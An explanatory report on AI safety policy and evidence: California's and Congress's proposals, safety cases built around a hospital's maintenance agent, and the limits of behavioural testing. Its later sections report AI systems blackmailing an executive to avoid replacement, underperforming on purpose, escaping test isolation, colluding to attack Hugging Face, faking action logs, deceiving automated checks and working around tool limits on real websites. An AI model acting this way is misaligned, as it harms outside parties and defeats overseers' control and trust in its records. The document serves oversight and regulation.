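California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, released on November 18, mainly proposes that the state, not companies, set baseline standards, with independent testing during training, development and use. Current state law lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds, so this is a big change in little more than a year. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

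The report also recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lieu also has a federal bill on shutdown. A shutdown requirement is easier to check than a limit on catastrophic risk, because a regulator can watch a drill. An inspector could, without warning, ask the vendor of the booking company's maintenance agent to stop every copy, then time the shutdown and test whether bookings still work.

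A successful shutdown drill is limited evidence that a shutdown would work in an emergency. An agent that behaves well during a drill may behave differently when it has a reason to avoid being stopped, and a developer ordered to shut it down can't stop copies running on other people's computers. The harm may also be done before anyone notices the emergency. A shutdown power is therefore best thought of as a backup, like a generator at a nuclear plant, because it reduces the damage from some failures but doesn't show that failures are rare.

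California's most unusual recommendation is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The concern is that people could lose the ability to understand or control the resulting models. Evidence about today's model would also be weak evidence about a successor that no person had designed.

A cap would limit an activity instead of a risk, so the state could impose one without first estimating the probability of disaster. But the state would need a way to measure the activity. If self-improvement counts only when there is no human input, a company could stay under the cap by having one engineer click "approve" on every design. If the cap covers any use of AI in research, it would stop ordinary work such as using a model to fix bugs in training software. A workable rule might count the decisions that people actually examine, or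 require a person to authorise each large training run. Either rule would need inspectors with access to the company's internal records.

### Where the proposals stand

According to Hashim and colleagues, each of the three main bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. California's recommendations also combine outside checks with emergency powers. The proposals differ more over who decides what is safe enough and whether a developer needs permission before release.

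| Proposal | Who sets or applies the standard | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed IVOs, with methods the Commerce Department approves | Emergency order for an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | New Commerce regulator; least prescriptive of the three bills | Government can block dangerous models | Summary released November 19 |
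| SAFE AI Act | New Commerce regulator, with outside checks | Emergency authority over serious and immediate dangers | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Approval required before release | New Senate bill |
| California's report | The state | Immediate shutdown, and a cap on self-improvement | Recommendations only |

The biggest change during 2026 concerned state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden them for three years. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its broad override made it worse than no law. The July bill narrowed the override to new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, targeting laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation's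 *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the narrower override, and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

There is a reasonable case for one national rule. A catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border, and companies could spend money on safety that they would otherwise spend on complying with overlapping laws. The July bill was also stricter in some respects than the state laws it would have replaced. But overriding state laws stops states from acting if the federal standard proves too weak, and Congress can take years to correct a mistake, while California went from its first law to proposals for a much stronger one in about a year.

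As of December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a discussion draft on December 2 (Targeted News Service). In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week, but Schiff's is the only Senate bill among the three.

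None of these bills is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will expire, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The White House's SI Force has moved faster on one point, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

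## How is a safety case for an AI system built, and would it convince a sceptical reviewer?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. California already requires one from robotaxi companies, and it could also help an IVO judge an AI developer's precautions. Besides reporting test results, the author has to explain why the tests were the right ones and why passing them means the system is safe.

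Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. They suited a regulator that set goals and left the operator, who knew the plant best, to decide how to meet those goals and show that they had been met. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required safety cases for offshore installations. Carmakers, health services and the managers of high-rise buildings now write them too.

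### A safety case for a hospital's agent

Suppose a vendor wants to sell a hospital an AI agent that maintains its appointment, laboratory and prescribing software. The vendor says the agent "will not cause serious damage while maintaining the hospital's software", which is too vague to check.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends six steps for turning a promise like this into an argument. The developer describes the system and the decision at stake, lists the outcomes that must not happen, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as who can reach the servers. It then divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part alone, and finally assesses the parts acting together. For the hospital, the result might look like this, with invented figures.

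| Element | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent will cause serious damage no more than once in 100 years of this work | The four sub-claims below |
| Context | One model version, for twelve months, making 1,000 changes a year. "Serious damage" means injury to a patient, permanent loss of records, or more than an hour without the prescribing software | Contract and access settings |
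| Sub-claim: hazards | The vendor and the hospital have found every important way the agent could cause serious damage | Workshops with nurses, pharmacists and engineers; records of past failures |
| Sub-claim: agent | No more than one change in 1,000 is dangerous | 3,000 changes to a copy of the hospital's systems, none of them dangerous |
| Sub-claim: check | The hospital's engineers stop at least nine in ten dangerous changes before they go live | Engineers caught 96 of 100 faults that the vendor had planted |
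| Sub-claim: recovery | Staff undo at least nine in ten of the dangerous changes that do go live before they cause serious damage | 30 drills, all successful |

The reasoning that joins the sub-claims to the top claim is mostly multiplication. The agent makes up to one dangerous change a year, the engineers miss a tenth of these, and staff fail to undo a tenth of the ones that get through:

1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.01 incidents a year

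That is one incident in 100 years. Each set of tests is just large enough to support its rate with 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that the list of hazards is complete, which no test can confirm.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form, according to Feakins and colleagues.

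### How doubt about one step reaches the top claim

The check by the hospital's engineers is the weakest step. The vendor planted the 100 faults, and they were probably the kind that people think of, such as a deleted table or a missing password check. An agent's mistakes may be harder to spot because they have already passed the agent's own tests and come with a convincing explanation. For example, the agent might tidy up the prescribing software and slightly change how it rounds children's doses. The program would still run, and the engineer might approve the change.

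If the engineers catch only half of such mistakes, the expected number of incidents rises from 0.01 to 0.05 a year, or one in 20 years. The recovery step is also in doubt. Staff reversed faults within minutes in the drills, but they had been told that a fault had occurred. Nobody would alert them to a rounding error, and a mistake subtle enough to get past an engineer may also get past a busy nurse. If staff also undo only half of these changes in time, the hospital can expect a serious incident every four years, which is 25 times the limit.

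A reviewer can see the same effect without estimating any new rates. If she is 95% sure of each of three sub-claims but only 60% sure that the check works as well as stated, she can be at most 60% sure that all four are true. Another 10,000 clean tests of the agent would not raise that limit unless the vendor rewrote the case to depend less on the check.

The vendor could repair the case by testing the engineers on real mistakes the agent made during development. It could also narrow the top claim by removing the agent's access to the prescribing software.

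### Four arguments that an AI system is safe

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make into four types, and much of the later work on AI safety cases builds on theirs. They illustrate the types with four possible reasons to believe that someone won't steal a diamond: the person is an infant, the person is in jail, the person isn't the kind who steals, or the head of a security firm vouches that the diamond is safe.

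The infant represents an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. Testers work out how the system could do the harm and design safer tasks that require the same skills. If the system might break into a company's servers, for example, they could ask it to find weaknesses in a practice network. The developer then trains the system on examples of people doing these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. If it still fails, even at much easier versions of the tasks, the developer can claim a margin of safety.

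Inability arguments were practical and strong for the models of 2024, but they stop working as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues expected that any system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The hospital's vendor could not use an inability argument, because an agent that can repair the prescribing software can also break it.

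Developers would then turn to control arguments, which hold that outside safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop the system from causing the harm even if it tried. If the system becomes capable enough to get around them, the developer has to argue that it can be trusted to behave safely, which is much harder. Rare inputs may set off behaviour that no test revealed, and tests struggle to rule out that a system might behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems would probably need fundamental research advances.

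The last type is deference, in which people rely on credible AI advisers because the systems have become too complex for people to assess. Somebody must first show that the adviser is trustworthy, so deference moves the problem to a different AI system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of part of its risk assessment. Anthropic's executives still make the decision, so this is not yet deference.

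Events have roughly followed the predicted order. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a case that models won't sabotage the company's work may at first rely heavily on what they cannot do. As that becomes harder to argue, the developer is expected to add restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people. Developers still argue from inability, but where they once claimed that a model could not do serious harm, they now claim that it could not do so without being noticed.

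### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the method. Engineers in other industries start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system is retired, whereas AI researchers mostly write about a finished model that is about to be released.

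Feakins and colleagues also found faults in how AI researchers build the arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record doesn't support safety cases that leave out the methods those industries use.

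Their own case study starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. It covers two hazardous events: a model only appearing to share its developers' goals, and a model helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For both, the developer has to show that it has controls during development, at release and afterwards.

In their weapons example, the model learns relevant science from training data that is too vast for the developer to remove all of that science. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Recording this decision makes it much harder for a company to end up taking a risk that nobody decided to accept.

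The case study shows when to do safety work, but it can't strengthen the evidence. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut a model's rate of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. If the hospital's agent schemed in 1% of the changes it made, it would scheme ten times a year.

Their advice is also hard to follow for companies that build on someone else's model. The hospital's vendor can decide early that the agent will never touch the rules for doses, but it can't say much about how the model was trained unless the developer tells it.

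### What companies publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for two of the four categories that make them up. Risk analysis includes stating how much risk is acceptable, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

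| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

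A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so companies could improve a lot without inventing new practices. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This is the most serious gap for a safety case, because a developer that hasn't set a tolerated level of risk has no clear top claim to prove.

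The scores measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behave, so a company that breaks detailed promises would outscore a careful one with a vague document. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write the framework that came third. They published their reasoning for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check whether the scores are fair.

Anthropic's score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. Under the old policy, the company promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because stopping alone could leave less careful companies in the lead. If risk across the industry is high, Anthropic may still go ahead, partly on the grounds that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. A nuclear operator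 could not use that argument to defend a dangerous reactor. When the argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision, the company's board and an independent trust have to approve.

The new policy also requires a risk report every three to six months. These reports are much closer to safety cases than the frameworks are. The 186-page August report bases its assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, on eight claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and another is that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong.

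*Claim 1*, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, supports most of the other claims, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic often reasons that a type of misalignment is unlikely because nobody has seen it. The lack of sightings is good evidence only if the models couldn't have hidden the misalignment. Doubt about Claim 1 therefore weakens the claims it supports, as doubt about the hospital's engineers does. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that its models may be better at hiding than it believes.

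The August report shows that a company will sometimes publish a less favourable conclusion than before. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But a regulator could not easily compare "low" with a legal limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

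The report also disclosed that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A safety case that assumed the filters were always on would have been wrong about those exchanges, however good the filters were. This is why Clymer and colleagues want developers to justify their assumptions about the setting before they argue about the model.

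### When the developer writes its own case

In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the engineers had missed serious dangers, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe and looked for evidence to support that belief.

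AI developers have the same reason to look for reassuring evidence, and a lot of money depends on the release. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also pay outside experts to write a "risk case", the best argument that the system is dangerous, and then hear both sides as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the idea's proponents meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. These objections are a reason to be careful, but they aren't evidence that using a risk case alongside a safety case would fail for AI.

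Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further. He thinks writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning, and he would rather they reported the evidence about risk. The best reply is that an explicit argument at least shows critics what to challenge, because it identifies which test results the developer is relying on, and the results alone don't show that.

An external review of a Google DeepMind safety case supports this reply. In 2025 the company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It said a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and some awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests suggested that Gemini did not have both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the developer's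 bias.

The reviewers disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. The failure was estimated to cost about $2 billion in Britain alone, more than the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code, which is below that threshold. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case was about deliberate harm. But a scheming model could also cause harm through a single bad change that gets past ordinary checks, such as the hospital's engineers.

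The reviewers judged the tests moderate evidence that Gemini was bad at the stealth tasks DeepMind had set, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. If it was only research, they held it to a demanding standard. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, because otherwise they could not have found the premise they attacked.

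But critics can't attack a danger the developer never thought of, because it doesn't appear in the argument. The reviewers dealt with this by making their own list of ways the model might cause harm and comparing it with DeepMind's. One round of review took six people about four months of work in total. Anthropic plans to ask its outside reviewers for comments within 30 days.

Publication helps only if the developer is candid. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was wrong to be sceptical of such reports at first, because Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to. He adds that this holds only if the company is not silently leaving out the worst of it.

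### Does the person who decides understand the case?

A hospital director could approve the agent after reading a polished safety case that she doesn't understand. This is becoming more likely as companies release models faster and use AI to write the safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring decision-makers to show that they understand what they are approving.

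The decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. She should be able to explain each in her own words, trace the reasoning, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how it would need to be revised. In one proposed test, she has to defend the case without help from AI. In another, she has to find the flaw in a plausible argument produced by an AI system.

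The hospital director doesn't have to understand everything. She keeps a list of what she doesn't understand and notes whether her decision depends on each item. She can approve the agent without knowing how the vendor's tests work, as long as she has good reasons to trust the people who do and knows what would follow if they were wrong. But she isn't ready to approve it until she can say what would happen to patients if the engineers caught only half of the agent's mistakes.

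Barrett and colleagues tried the method in a role-play about RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team hoped to reuse DeepMind's safety case, but that case covered use inside Google, with Google's oversight. It also dealt only with severe harm, which the team took to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. AI developers do not currently publish safety cases that their customers can build on, so the hospital's vendor would have the same problem.

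The team could not make a convincing case for using the agent as planned. It added controls and changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. This is encouraging because an exercise meant to check understanding changed the decision. But the company was fictional, the people developing the method ran the trial, and they have not yet given the tests of understanding to any decision-maker.

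The hospital director could make a similar change. For six months, the agent could work only on a copy of the hospital's software while engineers collected its real mistakes. The vendor could then mix those mistakes with harmless changes and measure how many of the mistakes a new group of engineers caught.

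## Can tests show how an AI will behave when it is not being tested?

The vendor in the hospital example had its agent make 3,000 changes to a copy of the hospital's software, and judged the agent only by what it said and did. This kind of test, called a behavioural evaluation, provides most of the evidence about the safety of AI models. The vendor's test predicts real behaviour only if the agent works on the hospital's own software much as it did on the copy.

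### What behavioural evaluations establish well

Testers write a set of tasks, give the model the tools it needs, record each step it takes and score the result. The scorer can be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail. A red team might write a bug report containing a hidden instruction to delete patient records, then keep rewording the instruction until the hospital's agent obeys or time runs out.

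A single success in a test proves that an AI has a capability. If an agent breaks into a practice network once, its developer can no longer claim that it can't. A failed attempt proves much less, because the testers may have given poor instructions or too little time. Tests can also measure how often a fault occurs, if testers can define the fault exactly and run enough realistic trials.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability and to put limits on faults such as bias. They single out AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore, as mostly limited to claims that its tests can support. Their charge of "fragile assurance" applies to other kinds of claims.

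### Four steps to a sceptical conclusion

The dispute is over claims that a model lacks some property. The main example is the claim that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that influences its actions but that its visible behaviour in tests does not reveal. Seth and Sankarapu argue as follows.

1. Governments now require evidence that AI models lack certain dangerous properties, such as hidden objectives.
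2. A behavioural evaluation records only what a model says and does during the test.
3. A model that hides a property during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. So the record cannot show that the property is absent.

Suppose training had given the hospital's agent the goal of closing as many repair requests as possible, even if that harmed patients. If the agent recognised the vendor's tests and worked carefully during them, the vendor would see 3,000 clean changes, just as it would with an agent without that goal. Another 300,000 tests would not reveal the goal if the agent recognised those too.

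The conclusion follows if concealment always works. To see what happens when it sometimes fails, let c be the probability that a model with a hidden objective gets through all the tests without revealing it, and assume that a model without one always passes. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of a hidden objective after clean tests = c × odds before the tests

Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 10% chance of a hidden objective, or odds of 1 to 9. If c is 1, clean tests leave her estimate at 10%. If c is 0.1, they lower the odds to 1 to 90, or a probability of about 1%. The tests are worthless only if concealment is perfect, so their value depends on how well models can conceal a hidden objective and whether anyone can measure that.

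### Do governments really require proof of absence?

To support the first step, Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 governance instruments, including laws, technical standards, voluntary codes and national strategies. They count 17 as new since 2019 and use the other four for comparison. For each instrument, they estimated how much access to a model is needed for the required evidence, and compared that with the access outside evaluators could routinely get in 2024 and 2025. A green rating means that outsiders can already check the claims, amber that they could with special access, and red that nobody has the necessary access at scale.

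Seth and Sankarapu rated sixteen instruments amber and three red: the EU's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. They rated Singapore's partly green and gave a UN resolution no colour. They found no instrument whose claims outsiders could fully check.

The colours depend heavily on judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge. SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act have the same entry for access, but SB 53 is red and the AI Basic Act is amber. SB 53 is red because Seth and Sankarapu infer a requirement that the law doesn't state. The law requires a company to publish summaries of its risk assessments, and they infer from this that the company must be able to establish that its model has no hidden objectives.

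They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text. One of the four was SB 53, which they wrongly describe as having no civil penalties. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. The paper's text counts four red instruments but its table shows three, apparently because the text counts SB 1047 twice.

So the first step is wrong about California's law, and probably about many of the others. Seth and Sankarapu partly concede this, noting that many of these rules deliberately require a documented process instead of a proven result. But the argument still matters to anyone interpreting the documents. A legislator who reads that a model passed its loss-of-control tests may well conclude that it has no hidden objective. Some safety cases also depend on the model having no hidden objective, especially those arguing that a very capable system can be trusted.

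### How well can models recognise a test?

The third step requires a model to recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and then to change its behaviour without making a mistake. Bengio and colleagues warn that as models get better at this, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 conversations and agent records, some from each, and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher probability about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Models released since may well have closed that gap.

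An AI can behave very differently when it thinks it is being tested. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), cited by Seth and Sankarapu, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and had access to the company's email. It learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. The belief may not have caused the whole difference, since a model already inclined to blackmail might also be more likely to treat the situation as real. If the belief did cause the whole difference, a test that the model recognised would understate the real rate of blackmail by a factor of about eight.

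The same figures are evidence against the third step, at least for that model. Even when it thought it was in a test, it used blackmail in about one run in 15, so 100 runs would almost certainly reveal the behavior.

Models can also do badly on purpose, so that testers underestimate what they can do. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a contest to see whether this could be detected. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform in tests. A second team could not reliably tell which ones. But when it gave the underperforming models a little extra training, using a single correct example of the task, they regained their full ability. The same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. A regulator who only wants to know what a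 model can do may not need to know whether it was.

Extra training helps much less with a hidden objective. A trainer can show a model the correct answer to a chemistry problem, but can't prepare examples for a goal that nobody has thought of.

### Concealment as a measurable skill

A developer can answer Seth and Sankarapu by testing how well its model can hide things. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the model's poor results in tests of stealth and situational awareness. If a model can't hide even simple things while being monitored, c is probably small, and clean results on other tests are more reliable.

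A model skilled at concealment could fail a concealment test on purpose, but it would already need much of that skill to do so. A developer that tests every new version would expect to see the skill growing before the model could hide it, unless it appeared suddenly between two versions. Failing the test is therefore good evidence that a weak model can't conceal its behavior, but this evidence becomes less convincing as models improve. The same is generally true of arguments that a model is safe because it lacks an ability.

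Seth and Sankarapu want developers to supplement behavioural tests with evidence about a model's internal computations, but concede that the methods for obtaining this evidence are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own. They say they would substantially revise their view if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

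### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents nevertheless found one another through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. California has since sued OpenAI.

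Most of the agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the task requires. Agents given these tasks soon worked out the correct answers another way, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer not obtained in the required way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

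The agents also hid little in their reasoning, which these models write out before they act. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reason for continuing anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Behavioural evaluations can record this reasoning, so a model hiding an objective would have to keep it out of its written reasoning too. METR found that agents worked hard to deceive automated checks but rarely, and only weakly, considered how to avoid detection by people.

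The recorded actions were less reliable. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their own action logs, and about 7% succeeded in faking some entries, all in small trials that METR found easy to spot. Seth and Sankarapu's second step assumes that the record shows what the model did, which a tester can rely on only if the agent cannot edit the log.

### What OpenAI had already seen

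In May, agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another in the same software store. By May 26 some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but advised that the run could continue. In early July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the store, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, but the agents found a new way around its controls the next day.

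OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It admits that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the message board's significance. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

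The warning signs in May and June were visible in the models' behaviour, so nobody had to look inside a model to find them. OpenAI saw them but failed to act. Its tests also had one gap, because it designed them for agents working alone. METR judged that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

### What the break-in does not show about intent

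METR had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. About 60 seemed mainly to want information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for task solutions or the records of other agents. None of this requires a secret goal of the kind Seth and Sankarapu worry about.

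The agents' behavior was not very reassuring either. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this social engineering.

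The findings come with large caveats. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately false. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training had produced the behaviour, which are probably the questions a regulator would most want answered.

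### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In one case, the model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 real ones, then compromised a company's application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The model stopped after determining that the account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise.

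Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Its belief that nothing was real seems to have made it more reckless, whereas in the blackmail experiment it behaved better when it thought it was in a test. Believing that it is being tested can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use, so a reviewer can't correct for this effect by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

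*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes four types of incidents that are less serious but may be more relevant to ordinary customers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

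The cases that Anthropic describes in detail arose during everyday work such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one of the forms was an invented tip to the police. In most of the cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that people give AI systems vague tasks every day.

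Claude, like the agents at OpenAI, seems to have been trying to finish its work. That explains what it did but does not rule out other goals, because a model with a hidden objective would also have reason to finish its tasks.

### Would more realistic tests have helped?

To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the safeguards it uses on released products. It says those safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not investigate this, but thought one of the safeguards, a filter for dangerous cyber activity, would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. The break-in is therefore fairly weak evidence about agents that customers can buy, but much stronger evidence about the risks of developing and testing models inside the company.

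Cybersecurity tests may also exaggerate the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. A regulator would need results from tests with the safeguards off, to find out what the model can do, and from tests of the complete product doing ordinary work, to find out what it tends to do.

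The second kind should include tasks that cannot be done. The booking company's maintenance agent will eventually meet a bug it has no permission to fix. Its vendor could plant 1,000 such bugs and count how often the agent reports the problem and how often it looks for a way around the restriction. Looking for a way around is a specified fault with a measurable rate, which behavioural evaluations handle well. But the agent might behave differently if it noticed that the bugs were planted.

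Realistic tests can put outsiders at risk. Anthropic's October cases came to light partly because its tests used the live internet, and the company responded by cutting off live access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. This makes outsiders safer, but the tests now show less about how Claude behaves on real websites.

### Watching the agent at work

Monitoring avoids part of the problem because it examines what an agent does in real use. But someone has to notice its warnings and have the authority to act on them. OpenAI's monitoring tool issued a warning on June 27, eleven days before the agents set up the message board they used for the attack, but the run continued.

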